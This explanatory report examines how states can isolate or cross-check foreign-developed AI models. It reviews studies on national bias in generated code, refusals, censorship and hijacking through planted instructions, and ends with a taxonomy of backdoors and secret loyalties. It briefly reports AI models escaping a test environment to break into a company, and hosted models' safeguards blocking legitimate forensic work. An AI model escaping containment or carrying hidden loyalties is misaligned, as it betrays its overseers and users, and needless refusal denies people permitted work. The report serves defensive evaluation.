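# Isolating AI systems from foreign developers and checking them with models from other countries

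## What isolation and cross-checking are, and what each can prevent

Governments and armed forces now use large language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text, to summarise documents, translate and write software. Developers in the United States and China train most of the strongest models, so most other states rent or download models from an organisation that answers to a foreign government. Isolation covers measures that limit what such a developer, or its model, can reach. Cross-checking uses a model from one country to examine the work of a model from another.

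An imaginary defence ministry, in a country that is neither the United States nor China, uses an American AI model that runs on its developer's servers. Each month the model summarises 100,000 reports and writes some of the code the ministry's staff rely on. The ministry is considering a Chinese open-weight model and a French one, and its officials disagree about what each would protect them from.

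### Where a model comes from and where it runs

A hosted model runs on servers that belong to its developer or a cloud company, and customers reach it over a network. Claude, GPT and Gemini, the best-known American models, work this way. *The best AI you can own is Chinese* (Ferrari, 2026) describes how the customer sends in data and gets back an answer while the provider keeps control of the model.

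The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers fixed in training that determine the model's output for a given input. Anyone with enough hardware can download, run and modify the model. Openness comes in degrees, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, and few developers also release their training data and code. A ministry may therefore have all of a model's weights but lack its provenance, the record of which base model, training data and later modifications went into it.

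The same model can run on its developer's servers or on someone else's. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, publishes its weights and also sells access to its own servers through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks*, notes that several American software developers send requests directly to model providers' servers in China. According to Ferrari, Microsoft was evaluating a version of DeepSeek V4 that would run on Microsoft's own cloud.

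A model can be tied to several countries at once, so calling it "Chinese" is imprecise. The law and government of the developer's country can compel the organisation that trained the model. The place where the model runs determines which courts and police can reach the machine. Whoever owns and operates the hardware can read what passes through it and can switch it off. If a Chinese open-weight model runs on an American company's servers in Frankfurt, the developer is in China, the machine is in Germany, and the operator is American.

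*Warning Regarding Certain Products of the Company DeepSeek* (2025), published by the Czech national cyber agency NÚKIB, sets out in detail the legal argument for considering a developer's country. NÚKIB holds that a country's legal system directly affects how far one can trust the companies subject to it. It cites China's 2017 National Intelligence Law, which obliges every organisation and citizen to support intelligence work. It also cites 2021 rules that require technology manufacturers to report security flaws to a Chinese ministry within two days and forbid them to tell foreigners about those flaws.

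### Exclusion, own machines and the air gap

People in this debate use "airgapping" loosely for at least three measures, and the differences matter a great deal to a buyer.

Exclusion bars an organisation from buying or using a developer's models, or products built on them. The Czech government banned DeepSeek's products from public administration in July 2025, according to bne IntelliNews' *Czech government bans DeepSeek in public administration*. Boston 25 News' *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* reported in October 2026 that the United States had ordered its federal civilian agencies to remove them too. Exclusion is usually based on the developer's nationality, but it doesn't have to be. The US Defense Department labelled Anthropic, an American developer, a "supply-chain risk" in March 2026, according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful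 AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026).

An organisation runs a model on its own machines by downloading the weights and serving them from hardware it controls. Ferrari's claim that open models used this way do not send anything anywhere is true of the weights, which are a file of numbers, but the program that runs the model, or a tool the model can call, may open a connection to the outside. *DeepSeek products pose a risk to university environments*, a notice from CSIRT-MU, a Czech university's security team, warns that a local installation can leak data through ordinary web requests unless someone blocks them.

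An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a system and the outside, so that data moves only on controlled physical media. CISA (2020), the US cybersecurity agency, similarly defines it as two systems having no physical connection and no automated logical connection. In practice, a person copies files to a removable device such as a USB drive and carries it across, as TechTarget's *air gap (air gapping)* explains. Vendors also use the term more loosely. IBM's *What is an air gap?* lists "logical" and "cloud" air gaps beside the physical kind and says they are less secure. A ministry whose supplier promises an air gap should therefore ask whether any cable or radio link connects the system to the outside.

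### Cross-checking

Cross-checking means using one model to review another's output, or comparing the outputs of both. The models come from different developers, here in different countries. In the ministry, the American model (the drafting model) might summarise a report, and the French one (the reviewing model) would read both the report and the summary and flag anything missing or altered. A person then decides which model is right, a step called adjudication.

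CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) shows how one model can check another's work. The security company had DeepSeek-R1 and other models write code, then prompted a separate language model to score each piece from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). To test this judge, a human annotator scored 85 of the responses using the same scheme, and the judge was 91 per cent accurate at identifying vulnerable code. CrowdStrike did not say which country's model did the judging, so the study does not show what using a model from another country adds.

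A reviewing model can be measured by its recall, the share of real faults that it flags, and its false-alarm rate, the share of sound outputs that it flags by mistake. At the ministry's volume, a false-alarm rate of even 1 per cent would send close to 1,000 good summaries a month to a human reader. It also matters whether the drafting and reviewing models' errors are correlated, meaning that both models go wrong on the same items more often than they would if their errors were independent. A reviewing model that shares the drafting model's blind spot will miss the resulting fault.

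The case for using a reviewing model from another country is that two developers under rival governments are unlikely to have planted the same fault. But models from different countries are not always trained independently. Thinking Machines Lab, an American developer, has disclosed that some of the training of its Inkling model drew on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, according to Ferrari.

### What can go wrong

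The three long-standing aims of information security are confidentiality, integrity and availability. *AI Integrity*, from the US think tank IAPS, applies them to AI. For a state that uses a foreign model, the corresponding harms are disclosure of data, corrupted outputs and loss of access to the model.

Using a hosted model discloses information to the company running it, even without an attack. Each API call carries the question, background material and often the earlier conversation. Fedasiuk puts the limit for DeepSeek's V3 model at 100,000 words per request. The ministry's current American supplier raises the same problem under a different law. In January 2026 a federal judge in New York ordered OpenAI to give twenty million de-identified ChatGPT conversations to news organisations that were suing it. Ferrari observes that OpenAI could comply because the records were on its servers.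 Any reports a defence ministry sent to OpenAI's hosted models would be on those servers too.

Corrupted outputs are wrong, slanted or unsafe results that come from the model itself. IAPS ranks the deliberate forms by sophistication. It worries least about systematic political bias, because standard evaluations can find it. A backdoor is a harmful behaviour trained into a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. A secret loyalty, which is more sophisticated still, is a concealed disposition to advance the interests of a particular actor, called the principal. Corruption can also be unintentional. In the CrowdStrike tests, DeepSeek-R1 produced vulnerable code in 19 per cent of cases when the prompt held no political reference, and in 27.2 per cent when the prompt gave the same coding tasks but mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely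 that DeepSeek trained for this, and suggests that political training left the model with negative associations that affected its code.

An eight-point gap is not large compared with the judge's error rate of about one in eleven. The judge's errors would not create the gap if they were equally common with and without the word "Tibet", but 85 hand-scored responses are too few to tell whether they were. CrowdStrike ran the raw downloaded model without DeepSeek's app or API, so any fault it measured was in the weights and would still be there if the model ran on a closed network.

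Loss of supply means that the model stops being available. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company could comply only by switching both off for all customers. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department. On 30 June Anthropic announced that the department had lifted the controls and that access would begin to return the next day (quoted in Willison 2026). The interruption therefore lasted at least eighteen days, and it affected allied countries as much as any others. Anthropic's other models remained available throughout.

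Chinese supply is uncertain in a different way. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that a draft from China's Ministry of Commerce could restrict the overseas deployment of models it deems "world-leading", and that Alibaba released its newest flagship Qwen model without the weights. A government ministry that already had a copy of a model could keep using it, but might never receive the next version.

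The table shows which harms each measure can prevent. The rows for using one's own machines and for the air gap assume an open-weight model. A closed model installed on a customer's premises still belongs to its provider, and the contract determines how long the customer can keep it.

| Measure | Disclosure of data | Corrupted outputs | Loss of supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | Stops the flow to the excluded developer only | Removes that developer's faults, leaves everyone else's | Ends reliance on that developer, leaves fewer alternatives |
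| Own machines | Stops the flow to the developer, if someone blocks outgoing connections | No effect | The copy in hand keeps working; new versions may not come |
| Air gap | Closes the network route; removable media and insiders remain | No effect | As for own machines, with slower updates |
| Cross-checking | No effect; a hosted reviewing model adds a recipient | Catches some faults, fewer where errors are correlated | Little, though the second model can serve as a spare |

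The "no effect" entry for the air gap needs one qualification. Malicious code on a closed network cannot send data out over the internet, so the gap can limit the damage a corrupted output does. But it does not make the output any less corrupted. A summary that omits a troop movement still omits it on a closed network, and code written there may later run on an open one.

Cross-checking has the opposite weakness, and it can undo an air gap. If the ministry installs the Chinese model on a closed network but has its hosted American model review the summaries, every report sent for review leaves that network. To keep the benefit of both measures, the ministry has to run the reviewing model on the closed network too, which in this case suggests using the French one.

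### Is country too coarse a test?

Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argues that sorting models by nationality is the wrong place to start. He draws on a July 2026 incident in which two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an American company that maintains a large public repository of AI models. Hugging Face first tried to use hosted frontier models for the forensic work, but their safeguards could not distinguish an attack from the investigation of one and blocked the material the company needed to submit. It then successfully used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Sherman reasons that if the United States had banned Chinese models, the company would have had only the tools that had just failed. He accepts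 that Chinese models could contain backdoors, but recommends judging particular uses, with evidence from tests that experienced security practitioners help design.

This is a good argument, and the ministry should take from it that a model's country of origin does not determine how useful it will be in an emergency. But it is hard to turn into a rule. A purchasing officer can find out where a developer is incorporated before signing, but cannot foresee every use of the product over the life of the contract. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* gives the example of code written for a startup that later ends up with a defence contractor. Regulators have settled for jurisdiction before. When the US Commerce Department prohibited Kaspersky's antivirus software in June 2024, it did so because Russian law compelled the company to cooperate with the intelligence services and the software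 had privileged access to users' systems, not because of how well the product performed.

That reply justifies only a rule about what a state buys for itself, though its supporters sometimes want it to justify more. The ban in Sherman's example would bind a private company. Even Just Security, which favours restrictions, predicts that a hurried general ban would fail because it could not recall weights that people have already downloaded. It calls for published tests first.

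A rule can also use both criteria. The NÚKIB warning names one developer, covers devices that access critical and other important state systems, and exempts security research. It also exempts DeepSeek's open models if they run locally and cannot communicate with the company's servers. A similar rule for Z.ai would have let Hugging Face run GLM 5.2 on its own machines.

However, the Czech exemption covers only where the data goes. So does the argument of Samm Sacks, a China technology specialist, in Semafor's *Chinese open-weight models reignite AI safety debate*, that safety depends on who "owns and operates" the server and not on who made the model. She is largely right about disclosure. But the developer's government can act directly to cut off supply, as Anthropic's customers found in June. For corrupted outputs, the developer's country is only a proxy for what is in the weights, and how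 good a proxy it is has to be measured.

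## Measuring whether a developer's country shows in a model's outputs

Researchers test for the influence of a developer's country by sending a model two requests that differ only in a name. One might ask for payment software for a bank in Tibet, and the other for the same software without saying where the bank is. If the code for Tibet has more flaws, or the model refuses to write it, the name is the likely reason. So far, such tests have found clear national differences in what models will discuss, but much weaker evidence of differences in the quality of their work.

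### The paired-prompt test

Suppose the ministry suspects that the Chinese model summarises reports about China less faithfully than reports about other states. Its staff take 50 reports of incidents at sea and make two versions of each, changing only whether the ship that rammed a fishing boat is Chinese or Indian. The model summarises each version several times, because language models choose their words partly at random and summaries of the same text can vary in quality. A scorer marks the summaries that leave out something important, and the ministry compares how often this happens in the Chinese and Indian versions.

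Nothing shown to the scorer, whether a person or another language model, may reveal which version a summary came from. The summary names the country, so someone has to replace the names with a neutral label before scoring.

Rewording a prompt to mention an industry can also change the task. Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran (2026), in *SecDrift*, tested whether models write less secure code when a request mentions an industry such as defence or nuclear power. They audited their natural-sounding industry prompts and found that the new wording had also changed which inputs the program should accept in six of nine tasks, and what the program should do in three. They therefore added a stricter version that changed only the terms, for instance replacing "users" with "operators". Automated scanners flagged 14.0 per cent of the programs written from neutral prompts, 13.2 per cent of those from prompts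 with swapped terms, and 11.4 per cent of those from the natural-sounding industry prompts. Neither of the last two rates differed significantly from the neutral rate, though the raw percentages alone could suggest that mentioning an industry makes code safer.

Smaller effects take more runs to detect. CrowdStrike found that vulnerable code from DeepSeek-R1 rose from 19 to 27.2 per cent when prompts contained trigger words. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise that large, at the usual threshold of statistical significance, a tester needs about 410 responses to prompts with the trigger words and 410 to prompts without them. This calculation treats every response as independent, but eight summaries of the same report are not, so the ministry would do better to add reports than to add runs.

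A test also needs a control country. A model may respond more cautiously to any request that mentions a foreign navy, and a tester who tried only the Chinese navy would mistake that general caution for bias towards China. The ministry's test uses India as the control. The ministry should also run the same pairs through its American and French models. Suppose the Chinese model omits something important in 12 per cent of summaries about Chinese ships and 7 per cent of those about Indian ships, while the French model's figures are 9 and 7 per cent. The Chinese model's gap is five percentage points and the French model's is two, so only the other three points could reflect the developer's country.

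All this works only for names that the tester thinks of trying. Finding a trigger that a developer has deliberately hidden takes other methods.

### Code for groups that Beijing opposes

CrowdStrike ran the best-known paired-prompt test of a Chinese model. It wrote 50 coding tasks and varied one line of the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's request. The line identified whom the model was coding for, such as "a financial institution" or "a government organization", and sometimes included a place or a group, such as Tibet, Taiwan or the Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. CrowdStrike used 121 versions of the line, including one with no additions, and sent every combination of line and task five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model.

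CrowdStrike announced that politically sensitive words raised the likelihood of severe flaws "by up to 50%", a relative increase. In its example of an industrial control system in Tibet, the rate rose by 8.2 percentage points, or 43 per cent over the baseline. The judge still found no severe flaw in nearly three-quarters of the code for Tibet.

It is hard to tell how much of this is chance. CrowdStrike says that mentioning the Falun Gong, Tibet or the Uyghurs (a mostly Muslim people in western China) had statistically significant effects, but it gives no confidence intervals and does not name its test. The Tibet figure comes from one version of the line, and each version produced 250 responses. Even if the words had no effect, two groups of 250 would differ by that much about 3 per cent of the time, so three or four such gaps would be expected by chance across the 120 comparisons with the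 baseline. Pooling every prompt that mentions Tibet would give a firmer answer. CrowdStrike may have done this before claiming significance, but it does not report the pooled rates.

The controls are also incomplete, because CrowdStrike ran the same prompts on two open models from Western companies but published only their baseline rates, not their rates with the trigger words. Writers at Lawfare, an American publication on national security law, therefore had to assume that the other models did less badly. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* reports that in CrowdStrike's tests, code for a user who claimed to belong to the Islamic State militant group had nearly twice as many flaws as usual. Beijing's sensitivities cannot easily explain that result. DeepSeek's model may write worse code for any group that its training text describes as bad, in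 which case a Western model might do the same.

The refusals are harder to dismiss. DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for the Falun Gong in 45 per cent of cases, while the Western models almost always wrote it. CrowdStrike could read R1's reasoning trace, the working text it produces before its answer. In the refused cases, R1 often wrote a full plan for the program in its trace, with snippets of code, and then gave a one-line refusal. Both the refusals and the flaws come from the model's weights, so running it on a closed network would not remove them.

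CrowdStrike thinks the flaws were probably unintended because they could result from emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow subject changes its behaviour on others. Whatever training DeepSeek used to comply with Chinese rules that require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" may have had this effect. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine the cause.

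*Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, by gersonkroiz, describes a failed independent attempt to repeat the result by two participants in MATS, a research training programme. They gave R1 a set of 20 tasks with two of CrowdStrike's triggers and a control, five times each, and had a language model score the code from 1 to 5. They then replaced the scores with yes-or-no questions about particular flaws. Later they tried general programming problems, then 282 samples from a public security benchmark that uses a scanner instead of a language model for scoring. They saw no noticeable difference between the triggers and the control in any of these tests.

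This weakens CrowdStrike's finding but does not refute it. With 100 responses in each condition, a test would miss a rise as large as CrowdStrike's nearly three-quarters of the time, and with 282, about a third of the time. In at least one of the experiments, the scoring model marked 85 per cent of the ordinary code as vulnerable, so the rate had little room to rise. gersonkroiz adds that CrowdStrike left out many details of its design and that neither experimenter had a security background.

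DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and has since released stronger models. Most of the later evidence on whether a customer's identity affects the code a model writes comes from one American contractor.

### Code for the United States government

In May 2026 Booz Allen Hamilton, which does much of its business with the US government, tested four Chinese models and one American model. Its report *What's in America's Code?* (2026) shows how much a "vulnerability score" changed when the system prompt said the code was for a US federal agency.

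| Model | Developer's country | Change in vulnerability score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | China | +130% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | China | +20% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | China | +5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | China | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | United States | −18% |

These are relative changes again, and in a composite score, so they do not show what share of programs contain a flaw. A rise of 130 per cent means the score more than doubled. The spread among the Chinese models matters more to a buyer than their average, because a rule that excludes all four would treat Kimi, which showed no change, the same as Qwen.

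The table rests on a small sample. According to Booz Allen's technical appendix, the study had 3,389 runs, but models refused so often that the firm scored only 1,016 outputs for vulnerabilities. That is about 200 per model, spread over eight tasks, 27 trigger phrases and five longer user descriptions. Booz Allen repeated the key tests up to 15 times but gives no confidence intervals, so a reader cannot tell whether DeepSeek's 5 per cent rise is noise. The firm still counts DeepSeek among the three Chinese models that wrote worse code for the US government. Refusals may also have distorted the comparison, since the code a model wrote when it did not refuse is not a random sample of what it would have written without refusals.

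Booz Allen did use a control country, but only for refusals. Its staff wrote requests for US agencies that concerned China, such as a tool to detect a Chinese state hacking group, and matched them with requests that concerned Russia. The comparison separates refusals caused by the type of work, which should occur in both versions, from refusals specific to China. Booz Allen states in the appendix that every Chinese model accepted the Russian versions and refused the Chinese ones "in all cases". Its own chart contradicts this, showing average refusal rates on the China-related tasks that range from 8 to 80 per cent across the Chinese models. The published list has nine matched pairs and two requests with no Russian version: an app for Chinese whistleblowers, which is also the example printed beside the chart, and a messaging service for Uyghurs abroad.

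Even so, the gap between models that refused up to 80 per cent of such tasks and Claude, which refused about 2 per cent, is too wide for these faults to explain. A defence ministry with an interest in the South China Sea can expect some Chinese models to decline some of its work.

The code results have no such control. The 27 trigger phrases included a Chinese government agency and, as neutral cases, a restaurant and a football fan club, but Booz Allen does not publish the vulnerability scores for them, so readers cannot tell whether Qwen writes worse code for the US government in particular or for any government. Some independent evidence suggests a smaller effect. Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran's study tested seven models, including a Qwen3 model and DeepSeek-R1, and the eight industries it covered included government and defence. No industry's code differed detectably from the baseline.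 The choice of model mattered more. Among the models that reliably produced code, the scanners flagged between 11.6 and 16.1 per cent of programs.

That comparison is also limited because its prompts varied the customer's industry but not nationality, and it tested a general Qwen model rather than Qwen3-Coder. Booz Allen says standard scanners missed many of the flaws it found, and Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran relied on scanners. When they read 90 programs of the kinds in which the scanners had reported nothing, they judged 24 of them vulnerable.

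Booz Allen says it has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws on purpose, and it found no backdoors in the code. In a webinar posted with *There are major risks with allowing Chinese LLMs to code*, its staff offered an explanation based on the models' reasoning traces. When some models read that the customer was a US agency, they produced up to 150 lines about what Chinese policy allowed, and then wrote worse code. But Qwen3-Coder, which had by far the largest rise, is not among the three models whose traces Booz Allen could read in full.

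Critics have also questioned whether anyone would write such prompts. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, told Fox News (*Chinese AI models raise sleeper agent fears*) that a government employee would be unlikely to name an employer such as the FBI, and that these keywords may themselves change the output. Booz Allen's staff replied that people do say such things, particularly at startups building something for a government contract. Lennart Heim, an independent AI researcher who found the study credible, told Fox News that a model can get this information without anyone typing it, since a model working on an existing codebase may read an agency's name in a licence notice at the top of a file. Heim's point seems the stronger reply, and it applies to the ministry, whose files carry its name. He also thought that the difference in security was probably not large in practice,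 and that deliberate sabotage was implausible.

Accounts differ on which systems Booz Allen tested. Its report and Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* both list cloud services and local copies among the test conditions, but a Booz Allen representative told Fox News that the team had used the Chinese models online. A hosted service may add its own filters or instructions, so a state that plans to download the weights needs results for the weights alone.

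Both firms profit from concern about this subject. CrowdStrike sells security software, and its post ends with an invitation to try it. Booz Allen recommends that the US government ban the Chinese models and have foreign models tested, and it advertises its own ability to test them. These interests don't invalidate the firms' measurements, but they make it more important for other people to repeat them. Neither firm makes this easy, and Booz Allen has blacked out parts of many of its listed prompts.

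The American result deserves the same suspicion. Claude's score improved by 18 per cent when the customer was a US federal agency. Booz Allen's staff guessed that mentioning the agency made the model attend to American security standards, and called this a "bias towards security". For the ministry, the quality of the output still depends on the customer's nationality. Booz Allen published no figure for any third country, so it is unknown whether Claude's score would improve as much for a Czech or Brazilian agency.

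### Censorship and hijacking

The US government tests AI models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Its assessments are relevant to foreign buyers because they cover whether a model repeats the positions of its developer's government and whether outsiders can take control of the model.

CAISI measures political influence by asking a model questions on subjects where the Chinese Communist Party has a known position, then calculating the share of the party's talking points that the answers agree with. In late 2025 CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Its answers agreed with about 26 per cent of the talking points when the questions were in Chinese, 7 per cent when they were in English, and very few when they were in Spanish or Arabic.

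The Chinese figure was close to that of DeepSeek R1-0528, a May 2025 update of R1 and the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. CAISI published a longer report on DeepSeek's models in September 2025, but it later added questions to its test, so the scores in the two publications cannot be compared. DeepSeek has also replaced the models that report covered.

Because a model's outputs differ between languages, a ministry whose analysts question the model in Chinese or give it Chinese documents cannot rely on an English test. It also cannot assume that the model will behave the same way in the ministry's own language as in English. The easiest remedy is to translate the questions and run them again.

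Hijacking is a security weakness with no obvious link to politics. An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks with tools such as an email account. An attacker can hide instructions in a message the agent will read, and a hijacked agent follows them instead of its user's. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), testers hid 31 publicly known attacks in emails, calendar entries and documents. For each combination of hiding place and malicious task, they picked the attack that worked best in a trial round, then measured how often it succeeded. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, was never hijacked.

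CAISI then used an automated system to search for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models in the comparison but fewer than the closed American ones. This harder test covered only one malicious task and one hiding place, so it supports only a rough ranking.

Some of the remaining gap may come from differences in safeguards, so it should not be attributed to nationality. In its security tests, CAISI ran the American models as their developers sell them, with extra safeguards around the model, but ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights on its own servers, without those safeguards. The figure is still the right one for a ministry that intends to run the downloaded model itself, though the ministry should plan to build its own safeguards.

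GLM-5.2 refused most requests that stated a malicious purpose, but it refused none of the ten tasks in which CAISI asked it to build working attacks on software without stating one. CAISI did not measure political censorship in GLM-5.2, so a good result on hijacking is not evidence of how the model answers questions on Taiwan. A result for GLM-5.2 also may not hold for the next GLM, which Z.ai may train differently, so a state that approves models by name has to test and approve each new version.

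### Whose side a model takes

Analysts at the ministry are more likely to ask a model to assess a dispute between two states than to ask it about the party line. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, tested whether models favour their developer's country in such disputes, and at what stage of training the preference appears. A developer first produces a base model by training it to predict text from a very large collection. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, using example answers and ratings. Bladon and Bent compared the two stages in seven small open-weight models: four Chinese, two American and one French.

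Researchers wrote 79 short incidents with blanks for two countries. In one, a military aircraft from country A enters country B's airspace, and B shoots it down. They filled the blanks with 28 pairs of countries, in both orders, and asked models which country had acted more justifiably and, separately, which had acted less justifiably. A model that really favours China should name China in answer to the first question and the other country in answer to the second. Only 31 of the incidents consistently produced this reversal, and the main results use those.

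Bladon and Bent report preference as log-odds, where zero is neutral. A score of +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in China's favour, and a negative score means the model favours the other country. The Chinese models scored as follows in English.

| Model | Developer | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Alibaba | −0.15 | +2.91 |
| Baichuan 2 7B | Baichuan | −0.25 | +0.17 |
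| GLM 4 9B | Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) | −1.47 | −0.10 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 01.AI | −0.47 | −0.72 |

Alibaba's Qwen ended with odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. None of the other three Chinese models ended up clearly favouring China, and post-training moved Yi slightly against it. The three Western models, Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and the French company Mistral's 7B model, all moved against China. So six of the seven models shifted in the direction one would guess from the developer's country. If each shift were a coin toss, a result at least that lopsided would come up one time in eight. A second test, which accounts for the size of the shifts, puts the chance at about one in thirty.

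Qwen's score overstates its bias in practice. When Bladon and Bent told Qwen to be as neutral as possible, its preference for China fell by about half. When they let it write a sentence or two of reasoning before choosing, its choices split almost evenly between China and the other country, although the underlying probabilities still leaned towards China. A ministry that reads written assessments should therefore test written assessments, because a forced choice between two lettered options can exaggerate a bias that barely appears in written answers.

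The model from Mistral, a French company, leaned against France when the incident was described in English and towards France when it was described in French. Bladon and Bent warn that the English result is weak because the model gave little weight to either permitted answer.

If national preferences form in post-training, then who did the post-training may matter more than who built the base model. A European company that does all the post-training on a Chinese base model itself might end up with little of the preference found in Alibaba's assistant. Bladon and Bent did not test this, and they accept that the base models may hold preferences their questions failed to bring out. They also cannot say whether any developer intended the result. The models they studied are far smaller than those a ministry would use for serious analysis, and they left out Taiwan, Xinjiang and Hong Kong, where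 they expected Chinese developers' preferences to be strongest.

A larger study of recent models found no favouritism towards the developer's country. Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *PowerBench*, tested 12 models from American developers and 12 from Chinese ones. They asked for help rather than opinions, and counted refusals. The requests involved gaining power or reducing someone else's, for instance by winning a licence that a competitor now holds. The researchers stated the user's country in the system prompt and the other party's in the request, and then swapped the two countries. The swap shows whether a model helps an American user against a Chinese rival more readily than a Chinese user against an American rival.

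Martorell and colleagues used better controls than the commercial studies did. They ran the same swap with pairs of neutral countries to measure how often a model changes its answer for no national reason. They also included requests that models tend to refuse but that would not change anyone's power. A DeepSeek model judged the refusals. In a sample of 60, it agreed with the majority of human readers 88 per cent of the time, and it agreed about as well with an OpenAI model.

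Swapping countries on opposite sides of the US–China rivalry changed the models' answers in a consistent direction more often than chance would explain, but swapping neutral countries did not. American and Chinese models were both more willing to help weaken a party on the American side than one on the Chinese side. For requests to take away another party's power without gaining any, the odds of refusal were 17 per cent lower when the target was the United States or one of its allies. The difference was similar for requests to take power for oneself, but it was not statistically significant. Martorell and colleagues had expected the bias to depend on the developer's country, but they detected no such pattern in any type of request.

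The effect is also small. Average refusal rates differed by at most 1.7 percentage points between the two directions, too little for an analyst to notice in daily use. The test covered only 24 models, so it could have missed a modest difference between American and Chinese developers.

These results are compatible with the refusals that CrowdStrike and Booz Allen recorded, because the *PowerBench* requests mention nationalities but not Taiwan, the Falun Gong or the Chinese navy. Chinese models differ most clearly from American ones on subjects where the Chinese government has a declared position and expects developers to respect it. On ordinary requests that involve a Chinese or American party, the developer's country has so far been a poor predictor of what a model will do.

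All 24 models answered with their reasoning switched off, and a single reply to an invented request is quite different from a ministry's real work. But a ministry could easily reuse the design, because Martorell and colleagues plan to publish their requests with a blank for the nationality. It could fill in its own nationality and then a neighbour's, and see which a model helps more readily.

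## Searching a model for hidden triggers and loyalties

Testers cannot find a trigger with paired prompts unless they think to try it. Ordinary acceptance tests have the same limitation, because a backdoored model answers normally whenever its trigger is absent.

### What a clean test result proves

Suppose the ministry draws 3,000 reports at random from last year's archive, has the Chinese model summarise them, and finds no bad summary. If the rate of bad summaries were p, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − p)^3000, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.1 per cent. The ministry can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the rate on reports like these is below about 0.1 per cent. At 100,000 reports a month, a rate just under that limit would still produce almost 100 bad summaries.

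The limit applies to the average failure rate across the whole archive. Suppose the model drops a paragraph whenever a report names one particular strait, and two reports in 100,000 name it. A random sample of 3,000 would contain no such report 94 per cent of the time. The ministry's limit would still be correct, since the overall failure rate is only 0.002 per cent, but the model would fail on every report about the strait. If the strait matters only in a crisis that has not happened yet, the archive may hold no reports about it, in which case sampling the archive could not reveal the fault.

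Testing the important kinds of report separately helps, but only for the kinds that someone thinks to test. With 300 faultless summaries of reports about the strait, the ministry could put the upper limit on the rate of faulty summaries for those reports at about 1 per cent.

### Triggers, narrow loyalties and general loyalties

Hidden behaviours differ in how hard they are to search for. In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon and colleagues (2026) urge researchers to prioritise secret loyalties. Their post about the paper, *a research agenda for secret loyalties*, places secretly loyal models on two scales. Activation breadth runs from models that respond to a single trigger, such as a password, to models that assess every interaction for an opportunity to help their principal. Action space breadth runs from models with one predetermined action to models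 that do whatever they judge would help most.

| Hidden behaviour | When it activates | What the model does | Example at the ministry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-trigger backdoor | On a set word or phrase | One set action | Omits ship movements when a report contains a code word |
| Narrow loyalty | Under a particular condition, however worded | Favours the principal in a limited way, in its own words | Recommends a foreign state's company when an analyst compares suppliers |
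| General secret loyalty | Whenever the model sees an opportunity | Whatever it judges useful to the principal | Softens a warning in one report and leaves a flaw in a program the next day |

A model can also combine a narrow trigger with wide freedom of action. *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a loyalty that stays dormant until the model receives a password, after which the model uses its own judgement to decide how to act.

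According to the same post, many detection methods work because a backdoor is a fixed link between an input and a behaviour, which a search can reconstruct. A general loyalty has no such link, but it does have a principal, and only a limited number of governments, companies and individuals are plausible candidates. The ministry can reasonably check whether a model favours its developer's government, whereas it could never list every possible trigger phrase. A tester can confirm a suspected trigger by typing it in and looking at the output, but confirming favouritism takes more work because it requires many varied scenarios, with other actors in the principal's place for comparison.

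General secret loyalties remain hypothetical. Kwon and colleagues leave open whether current methods could produce one, and IAPS judged that today's models lack the awareness and agency to scheme for anyone. IAPS made that judgement before the July break-in at Hugging Face, which makes the claim about agency seem less certain.

### Testing with the weights and without them

A customer of a hosted model can test it only by sending inputs and reading outputs, which researchers call black-box testing. The ministry could sample its American model at random, run paired prompts, question it about its aims, or have another model probe it in long conversations. The results would apply to the version the provider was serving at the time, and the ministry usually has no way to confirm that the provider is still serving that version a month later.

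Once the ministry has the weights, it can record a checksum, a short code computed from the files, to verify that the model it runs is the one it tested. It should also scan the files for ordinary malware, because Microsoft warns that an attacker can hide code in them that runs as soon as someone loads the model. Neither check detects behaviour trained into the weights. To look for such behaviour, testers use white-box testing, in which they examine the weights themselves or watch the model's internal activity as it processes text.

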